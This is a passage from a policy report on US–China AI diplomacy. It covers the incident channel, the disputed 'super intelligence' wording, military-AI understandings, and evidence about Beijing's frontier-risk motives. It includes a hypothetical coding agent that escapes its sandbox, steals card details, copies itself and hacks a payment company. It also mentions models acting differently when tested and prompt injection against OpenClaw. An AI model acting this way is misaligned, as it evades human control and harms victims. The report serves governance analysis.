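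Costigan raises a different objection, that China's promise to respect every country's approach to AI has obvious limits. Taiwan is developing a language model on its own government data and minority languages so that it depends less on Chinese models, and it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project. Most WAICO members have no such dispute with China, but the promise might not hold for one that wanted to train a model on material the Party dislikes.

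Schaefer also notes that China's earlier attempts to found organisations for governing technology have not been very successful, and she wants a broader range of countries to sign before she is convinced. The nine countries that had joined by November add Vietnam and Georgia to the list, but no country with a leading AI developer.

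## Talks between the Chinese and US governments

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, but the United States hasn't joined WAICO, so the two countries will need direct talks to manage frontier AI risk together. Their official (Track 1) talks on AI began in Geneva in 2024 and have since led to a statement on nuclear weapons, a formal dialogue and a plan for an incident channel.

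| Date | Who met | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024 | Officials, in Geneva | An exchange of views, with no joint statement |
| 16 November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, in Lima | A shared position that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi, in Beijing | An agreement to hold government talks on AI |
| 20 September 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, in New York | An American proposal for alerts about AI incidents |
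| 24 September 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Washington | An AI dialogue and an incident channel, announced over the next two days |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi, in Shenzhen | According to Bessent, an understanding on humans in military decisions |

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. White House and State Department officials led the American team. Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese team, so its head was a specialist on the United States rather than AI. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments never held a second round.

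*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) attributes part of the failure to the makeup of the delegations, and recommends that future ones pair senior officials with technical experts. In May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment acknowledged that some former American officials were sceptical of such talks. It still supported new talks, because Chinese models would probably soon match American ones at finding software flaws, and criminals could misuse either country's models anywhere.

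The one substantive result of the Lima meeting was the two presidents' affirmation that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their summaries. Neither can inspect the other's command system, so each has to rely on the other's word. The commitment is also narrow, because it places no limit on the use of AI in early warning, intelligence or targeting. If an AI system analysed satellite data and reported incoming missiles, a president with ten minutes to respond would still make the decision, as the statement requires, but almost everything the president knew would come from that system.

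It was probably easy to agree on, since no leader wants to hand over that decision. Still, it gave the two countries agreed wording on military AI that later talks could extend.

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May. American media reported that the agenda included unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Neither government confirmed these topics, according to The Wire China. Four days after the summit, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI (gov.cn, the State Council's website). DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* describes the promise of the new channels as uncertain. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) compares the two governments' summaries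 and finds that Washington's promoted deals, while Beijing's promoted a doctrine.

Bessent became the main American negotiator on AI. Shortly before the New York talks, the US government was open to discussing "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*). In New York, Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security and said the two leading AI powers should become more transparent to each other. Xinhua reported only that the two sides had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). The negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

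China's commerce ministry called the New York session the two countries' "first dialogue on AI" under their economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Using the trade consultations has a practical advantage, because the trade negotiators were already on their eighth round and answer to both leaders, whereas the Geneva group met once. But trade negotiators' job is to exchange concessions, and if they fall out over tariffs, one side may be tempted to cancel the AI session too. Few of the participants will also know how to test an AI model.

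At the White House on 24 September, Xi said China and the US could compete on AI but had more reason to cooperate, and should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He proposed that they keep talking about AI's risks and benefits, prevent its misuse together and keep it under human control. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

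ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the outlet that the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management might make the relationship more durable than personal diplomacy. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. Each government then published its own summary of what the two sides had agreed.

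### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House published the American version as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI. The Chinese version is the seventh item in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The State Council published the same wording, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes it next to the American text.

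| Subject | White House | State Council and Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
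| Terminology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention |

The two versions are so similar that negotiators must have settled most of the wording together. Both call the November meeting the "next" exchange, presumably because they count New York as the first. They differ slightly on the date, and "by November" allows for an earlier meeting. Sputnik's Chinese report translated the phrase as "before November".

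The real disagreement is over the White House's claim that Xi had agreed to Trump's terminology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, and he prefers "super intelligence" for all AI. When asked about the claim, a Chinese spokesperson said only that China "respects their choice of the term" and that the parties could seek consensus as AI develops (Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). China did not embarrass Trump by denying that Xi had agreed, but its officials kept writing "AI".

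The choice of word could matter in practice. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people, and an "SI incident" in that sense may not have happened yet. The American government clearly means something broader. Still, two officials would find it easier to decide whether an incident involving an ordinary coding agent belongs in the channel if their governments shared a definition instead of using two names.

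### Running an incident through the channel

For the channel to be useful, the two governments must agree on what triggers a message, who sends it, what it contains and how the other side responds. Suppose a company in Hangzhou is testing a coding agent on a Friday evening. The agent escapes its test environment, rents servers with stolen card details and copies itself onto them. Overnight, it breaks into a payment company in Ohio to get money for more computing power. On Saturday morning, the engineers find they have shut down only one of several copies.

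On Friday night, the company knows only that an agent has left its test environment. If every such escape triggered an alert, minor cases would soon fill the channel. By Saturday the agent is inside a company that moves money for American banks. That breach would probably count under Bessent's proposal for incidents that could affect national security, but much of the damage may already have happened. It would be better to trigger an alert when the developer can't stop the system or account for all its copies. Engineers could judge that within hours, without having to guess what the agent will attack next.

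The engineers can't call Washington themselves, so they have to tell their managers, who may hope to fix the problem quietly, and the managers have to tell the authorities. Somebody in Beijing then needs permission, on a weekend, to admit to the United States that a Chinese company has lost control of a model. Bessent negotiated the channel for the American side, but his department, the Treasury, doesn't run the country's cyber defences, so an alert that arrived there would have to go to another agency and then to Ohio.

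The message could be short. The Americans would need the addresses of the rented servers, the time of the escape, the stolen accounts, a way to recognise the agent's activity, and an estimate of how many copies are still running. They would not need the model's weights. It is harder to decide whether to disclose the software flaw that the agent used. The payment company has to know about it to repair its systems, but American intelligence agencies could use the same flaw against Chinese computers. Describing the flaw would also reveal how good the model is at hacking.

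The Americans then have to acknowledge the alert, warn the payment company, get the servers shut down and save the logs. They also have to decide whether to believe the warning, since a government could send its own hackers and blame a runaway agent. A detailed warning is fairly convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, but it looks like an excuse if American investigators have already traced the attack to Hangzhou. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China warns of the opposite mistake, taking an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by a government.

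The public texts leave nearly all of this open.

| Step | What the public texts and statements specify |
|---|---|
| Trigger | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", with no definition; Bessent has spoken of national security and of "serious" incidents |
| Sender | Either government; no office named |
| Content | Nothing |
| Response | Nothing |

*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out the missing definition. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it isn't clear what kind of notification each side would send. In mid-November the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). They may have settled some of these details privately, and they have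 good reasons not to publish contact details. They have less reason to keep secret what triggers an alert, because developers in both countries would have to know when to report.

Bessent wants either side to be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving its own models. This suits models that run on their developers' servers. But if a gang in a third country removes the safeguards from a Chinese open-weight model and attacks an American hospital, the developer may learn about it from the news. The victim's government would have to send the alert, and would in effect be asking for help in understanding what the model can do and how the hospital can recognise its activity.

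Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Such a line helps only if the other side answers, and China's defence ministry refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The two militaries agreed in September 2026 to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", so there may soon be two channels. Neither government has explained which one an official should use if an escaped AI agent gets into a military network.

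### The Shenzhen understanding

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This was more ambitious than the September texts, which mention neither testing nor release.

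After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. He gave three versions of the agreement in one CNBC interview, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| Bessent's wording | A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | A drone that picks its own target after an officer launches an attack |
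|---|---|---|
| Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" | Probably not allowed | Probably not allowed |
| AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed, if firing is not a major action | Depends on the size of the attack |
| No "major military operation" should start "without a human being involved" | Allowed | Allowed |

Navies have used automatic guns like this for decades, so neither military is likely to have accepted the broadest version. The narrowest version would still go further than the Lima statement, because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in requiring only human involvement, while Biden and Xi spoke of human control. An officer who approves a list of targets that nobody has time to read would count as involved. Reuters also mentions "other safeguards" but doesn't list them.

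This account is entirely American. Reuters quotes no Chinese official on the understanding, so Beijing might describe it differently. The idea fits what Xi said in Washington about human control of AI. But the September summit is a reason for caution. The White House announced then that both leaders had agreed on a term, while China's spokesperson would say only that China respected the American choice.

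It is also unclear whether the round of the dialogue due in November took place. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that it would "advance" the dialogue, which could mean a separate session of officials or just the leaders' conversation. The Reuters report on his interview mentions no such session, no exchange of testing methods and no opening of the incident channel.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters expects them to deal with the tariff cuts and the trade truce they left unfinished in Shenzhen. The G20 as a whole is unlikely to adopt rules on AI, since the United States is the host and has asked it not to govern the technology, according to Stan. The two leaders could still use their meeting to open the incident channel or name the offices responsible for it, but neither government has announced that they will.

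### What each side wants

The American government wants Chinese cooperation on accidents without giving up its lead in AI. Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. Bessent calls the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

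Chip controls follow from the same view. The H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Bessent described it as second-tier and said Chinese companies had ordered few. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

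Chinese officials have complained about such restrictions since at least Geneva, and Xi was politely making the same complaint when he spoke of guarding against each other. China has also resisted American sanctions in other areas. When the Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil in the spring of 2026, Beijing ordered companies not to comply. A Chinese official might reasonably wonder what the Treasury would do with a report that a named Chinese company had lost control of a model.

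The leaders met in Shenzhen despite the new chip rules. Fudan University (2026) credited the May summit with making the two countries' dialogue on AI more pragmatic as competition over advanced technologies grew. For now, the two governments seem able to discuss AI accidents while they disagree over chip controls. That could change if the controls hurt Chinese developers more, or if a Chinese model caused serious damage in the United States.

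The two governments disagree more fundamentally about who should make rules for AI. In his Shanghai speech, Xi called for global coordination with an important role for the UN. Two months later, after the Washington summit, Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". An incident channel suits both positions because it creates no world body and limits nobody's development. Trump would see a shared limit on how powerful a model may become as global control, and Xi might see it as a way to keep China behind.

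### Cooperation without trust

Most current proposals therefore require very little trust. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices that requires no negotiation and is limited to cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. The Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China also calls a sweeping framework unrealistic. She proposes talks on terminology, technical exchanges on evaluation, scenario exercises, and communication about incidents.

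Excluding open-source policy avoids a quarrel, but the choice is debatable. The misuse of open-source tools was reportedly one of the three topics for May, and criminals in one country are most likely to get the other's AI through an open-weight model. The officials could leave each country's policy alone and still compare how their countries test a model's safeguards before release.

#### Shared terms

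Shared terms for incidents are the easiest proposal to carry out and would help the channel most. Since 1990 the nuclear industry has used a common scale with seven levels, from an anomaly to a major accident, which lets a government describe an event to other countries with one number. An AI scale could rank incidents by whether a system has left its test environment, whether its developer can still stop it, and how much harm it has done. The two governments could require an alert for any incident at or above the middle of the scale. The agent from Hangzhou would have risen through most of the levels in one night.

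The main difficulty is that *anquan* (safety) has a broad meaning in China. Chinese regulators might want to count a chatbot that spreads forbidden political content as a safety incident, and no American official could agree to report such incidents. A scale limited to loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons would avoid the problem, but China would have to accept a much narrower idea of safety than it uses at home.

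#### Mutual recognition of tests

Under mutual recognition, each country would accept the other's test results instead of repeating the tests. Governments do this for some electrical and telecommunications equipment, where both sides agree on what counts as a good test and a laboratory that cheats can lose its accreditation. Neither condition holds for frontier AI. The tests are immature, a model may behave differently when it detects it is being tested, and each government would have to rely on laboratories close to its rival's industry.

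A joint comparison of methods is more realistic. Experts from both countries could separately test the same open-weight model, then compare results and work out why any differ, without revealing secrets about closed models. American evaluators can already download the best Chinese models and test them closely, but Chinese evaluators can't do the same with closed American ones. China would therefore get less out of the exchange unless American companies offered some access, which MacCarthy and Schonander rule out.

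#### A nuclear agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) writes safety standards, which most of its members can treat as advice, and its inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Proposals for AI sometimes mix up these two jobs. An evaluation standard for AI would resemble the IAEA's safety standards. Chinese and American experts could help write it without giving anyone the right to enter a laboratory, and governments could adopt it in their own laws. Kratsios might still object to the agency that published it.

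The IAEA's inspections would be much harder to imitate, because people can secretly copy a model's weights, which they can't do with uranium. The IAEA is also a poor precedent for binding the strongest countries, because the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which of their civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI agency with the same rules would inspect nearly every other country but let the two whose companies build the most dangerous models choose what it could inspect.

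#### The Incidents at Sea agreement

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other at close range, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with two Soviet ships on successive days. In 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which required captains to keep clear of each other, stop aiming guns at passing ships and use agreed signals. The two governments also had to give notice of dangerous exercises, report incidents through naval attachés and meet every year to review complaints. The agreement did not limit the size of either fleet. Serious incidents became rarer, and the navies kept meeting even after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

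The 1972 naval rules are an attractive precedent because they made accidents between two rivals less likely without requiring them to trust each other or give up any weapons. A similar agreement on AI could ban tests of hacking agents on live foreign networks, require an alert when an agent escapes, and set up a yearly meeting where engineers discuss the year's incidents. But the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who is behind it, or whether anybody is, whereas a captain can see who is steering too close. The 1972 rules also applied to navies, which were under direct orders. Most AI agents belong to companies, so each government would first have to impose the rules at home.

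China and the United States have had a forum for maritime safety since 1998 and rules for encounters at sea since 2014, but in August 2022 China cancelled the forum's meetings to protest against a visit to Taiwan by the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. An AI channel would be just as easy to cancel, and it is currently part of trade talks, which are even more exposed to politics. It would be safer if the technical agencies that respond to cyberattacks ran it, provided that both leaders agreed in advance to keep it open during disputes.

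## Does Beijing act on frontier risk?

American officials who want Chinese help with AI accidents have to judge why China's leaders talk about keeping AI under human control. Some analysts think the leaders' concern about frontier AI risk is real and growing. Others think Chinese officials still mean control of information when they say "safety". A third group treats the language mainly as diplomacy, meant to win influence abroad and loosen American technology controls. These explanations imply different government behavior when safety requires money or time, so they can be checked, at least roughly.

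### Three explanations

Sheehan and Singer (2025) argue cautiously that the concern is real. They found that China still gave development more weight than risk in both words and practice, but thought that officials working out the technical details of risks and countermeasures may be giving substance to what used to be mostly symbolic. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Thompson interviewed a dozen experts, including Sheehan. He said Americans judge every incident by whether it means artificial general intelligence is close, while China's political leaders look at new evidence without a conclusion in mind. If so, alarming evidence could change the leaders' views quickly.

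In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026), who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that the Chinese mostly debate how to balance speed against control, rather than against safety as Americans do. Lee thinks the Party's immediate worry is that AI could weaken its command over information, data and social order. The main evidence is the state security minister's article of September 2026, which puts political security first and warns that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could trigger unrest. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control.

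Contacts close to the regulators gave Graylin much the same definition of safety, and he found little attention to biological or chemical misuse. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) also objects on moral grounds that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This objection could hold even if the state's concern about frontier risk were sincere.

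Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) describe China's AI governance efforts as a diplomatic offensive in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), from an Australian think tank, calls the campaign a self-serving way to catch up on the technology and export illiberal values. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* predicts that Beijing will reject any real limit on its ability to close the gap with the United States and would probably break any agreement it signed.

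The history of the talks gives this group some support. According to a participant from the Biden administration in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Chinese officials at first showed little interest in the subject, but agreed to discuss it after realising that other countries expected the United States and China to lead and that talking had little downside. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Chinese delegates in Geneva in 2024 hoped to get export controls lifted.

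The predictions below are inferences from these arguments, and the analysts might word some of them differently.

| Test | If the concern is real | If safety means information control | If it is mainly diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test for dangerous capabilities | Becomes binding, even for unreleased models | Covers content only | Stays voluntary, or becomes something to trade for chips |
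| Public money for safety | A growing share goes to research on misuse and loss of control | Goes to filters and monitoring | Goes to conferences and international bodies |
| Delayed or refused releases | Officials hold back a model for what it can do | Officials hold back a model for what it might say | Rare, and well publicised abroad |
| Safety that costs speed | Officials accept some delay | Officials accept delay only to protect political order | Officials accept no delay |

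### Binding duties

By early December 2026, no known Chinese rule required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The CAC's filing tests cover content, and both the agent guidelines and TC260's framework are voluntary. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, runs some of the tests closest to official ones. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes companies being invited to register for them, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline.

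This is the best evidence for the information-control explanation. Chinese officials can evidently write rules quickly when they are worried enough. The CAC published its draft chatbot rules less than five months after ChatGPT came out, whereas TC260 suggested registering very capable systems in September 2024 and nothing binding has followed. Chatbots were easier to regulate because officials already knew what they wanted to ban, while nobody knows how to test reliably for deception. That difficulty is a weaker excuse for not regulating cyberattack risks, which Chinese institutes already test for.

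Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing alongside Arcesati in July 2026, predicted that Xi's Shanghai speech would lead to more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may release. The closest measure since then is October's draft list of export controls. FDD (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, interprets earlier official discussions about such controls as a sign of growing concern over the hacking abilities of China's own models. Arcesati couldn't tell whether officials were worried about the models' behaviour or about know-how leaking abroad, but the draft seems to be mostly about leakage.

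### Papers, staff and money

Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports found that Chinese scientists published nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety in the half-year before May 2024. They published about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), which summarises the July 2026 edition. Concordia counted 11 key research groups in 2024 and 28 in 2026.

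Output therefore nearly quadrupled in two years, though these figures compare an average with single months, and AI research of every kind has been growing. The increase fits real concern better than the other two explanations, because censorship doesn't require research on whether models seek power, and diplomacy could be served by far fewer papers. But 20 of the 28 groups are at universities, where professors have some freedom to choose their subjects, so the count is better evidence of scientists' concern than of ministers'. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten.

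The share of public AI funding spent on safety would be a much better test, because officials set that share. Nobody seems to have published the figure. Nick Corvino, whose essay EconoTimes discusses, says independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Charity is unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion yuan (about US$2 billion) went to scientific research, but the statistics don't show how much went to AI safety. A foreign foundation has to register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner and send the money through the partner's bank account. The state is therefore probably the only funder that could expand the field quickly, and a budget line for AI safety would be a strong sign of concern.

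Procurement requirements would be almost as revealing. If a ministry buying a model for the power grid made suppliers prove they had tested it for loss of control, developers would run those tests regardless of what the CAC required. Analysts on all three sides seem to have no count of such tenders, so this remains untested.

CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese developers each have only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. Employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and that slowing development is widely seen as too costly. CMLKevin and Sun hope to place their own team in these companies and are asking for donations, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. Still, their estimate fits Graylin's finding that Chinese laboratories treat safety as a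 matter of compliance.

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American economics think tank, gave Thompson another explanation. Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and think they can piggyback on American work on alignment and security. This saves money but is risky if American developers keep their best methods secret or the methods don't work well on other companies' models.

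### Models held back

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the clearest Chinese case of a release delayed for a reason other than content. The company planned to withhold the weights for only two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of hacking.

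There is no public sign that officials ordered the delay, so it is evidence about Z.ai more than about Beijing. There is also no known case of the Chinese government refusing or delaying a domestic release because of a dangerous capability. The American government came closer in June 2026, when the Commerce Department placed controls on Anthropic's latest products because of their hacking abilities, though it later removed them, as FDD notes.

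Several other Chinese developers became more careful in the autumn, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model and became the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. These steps are a big change from earlier practice. An analysis Thorbecke cites found published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026.

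Alibaba also kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed, but this is weak evidence of caution. Laboratory heads had told Graylin in July that Alibaba closed some models for business reasons. He also found that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad, where customers may expect safety reports. The companies may be responding to their market. If so, their new caution doesn't support any of the three explanations of what the government wants.

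### Restraint

Chinese officials have shown no willingness to slow AI development for safety's sake. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay describing grave risks from AI and a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Lim (2026) reports in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that the Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded sharply on 14 September. The ministry dismissed the idea of a slowdown as "fearmongering", and state media called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Lee.

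Each of the three groups can cite this response as support. But an official who sincerely feared AI might still reject a plan from someone who hoped China would lose the race, and two governments that fear an accident can still race because each fears the other more. Lim argues that Beijing mainly wants an equal part in setting the standards. Trump didn't want a slowdown either. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

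The domestic targets are stronger evidence, because no foreign rival sets them. Under the AI Plus programme, China aims for more than 90% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030, although it still has no binding standard for stopping an agent that misbehaves. Companies are also in a hurry. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Thorbecke reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie has also said self-improving AI will need international cooperation to be safe.

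### Why each group has a point

"Beijing" is a group of institutions with different jobs. Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control, and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed. The people most worried about frontier risk work at universities and labs such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and seem to have far less authority. The division is rough, as Lee admits, because the CAC also supervises the committee that wrote the safety framework.

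Chinese agencies have warned of different risks from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. In March 2026 the national computer emergency team warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, and that it might misinterpret what users wanted. According to AI Safety in China, the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" a week later, which warned that OpenClaw could spread misinformation. An analyst who read only one of these warnings would miss either the concern about unreliable agents or the concern about misinformation.

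*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that since 2017 policy has moved between control and growth as China's view of its own technology and economy has changed. By its account, the recent attention to frontier risk may partly reflect confidence in Chinese models and could weaken if those models suffered a serious setback. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority, judging it unlikely in the near term. The theory journal *Qiushi* has since warned about human survival, so at least some people close to the leadership now take the danger more seriously than the think tank did.

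The wish for political control can also lead to concern about frontier risk, since a rogue AI could threaten the Party's hold on power, as Thorbecke points out. This gives officials a strong reason to prevent a rogue AI in China, but a weaker one to stop foreign criminals from misusing a Chinese open-weight model.

The scientists are slowly gaining influence. AI Safety in China reports that in March 2026 TC260 put Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, in charge of its new working group on AI safety. Zhou has called for anticipating frontier risks, and the group's work could eventually lead to standards that developers must follow.

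### The evidence that separates them

Xi's speech in Shanghai, the founding of WAICO, the scientists' dialogues and the agreement to hold talks with Washington each fit all three explanations. China's official summary of the Shenzhen meeting has one line on AI, which calls for more coordination, preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". That line also fits all three, since it could reflect worry about AI, censorship or diplomacy.

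Safety work is more useful evidence when it has a downside for China and does little for its image abroad. The same think tank that ranked loss of control so low also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. According to Thorbecke, a Shanghai laboratory with ties to Fudan University tested five leading open-weight models and found that the basic building blocks of loss of control were already appearing. Such findings are awkward for a country that promotes open models and don't concern political content, so they count against the idea that Chinese safety work is only diplomacy or only censorship. However, the researchers who produced them probably can't stop a model from being released.

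China's requests in the talks will also be evidence of its motives. Graylin most often heard requests for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. He thinks sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but wrong that deals are pointless, since even a self-interested agreement could let each side check more of what the other does. The diplomatic explanation would look much weaker if Chinese officials exchanged testing methods without asking for chips or delistings in return, and stronger if they broke off the dialogue over the next round of chip controls.

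For now, information control best explains what the government forces companies to do, and diplomacy explains much of what it offers other countries. Real concern about frontier risk best explains the growing work of the institutes and the standards committee. The government has done more to prepare for frontier risk than to act on it. The safety standards that the NDRC promised in November may be the next good test of its motives. Requiring developers to check for dangerous capabilities before using a model internally would be strong evidence of real concern, while standards that only add more questions about forbidden content would strengthen the case for information control.
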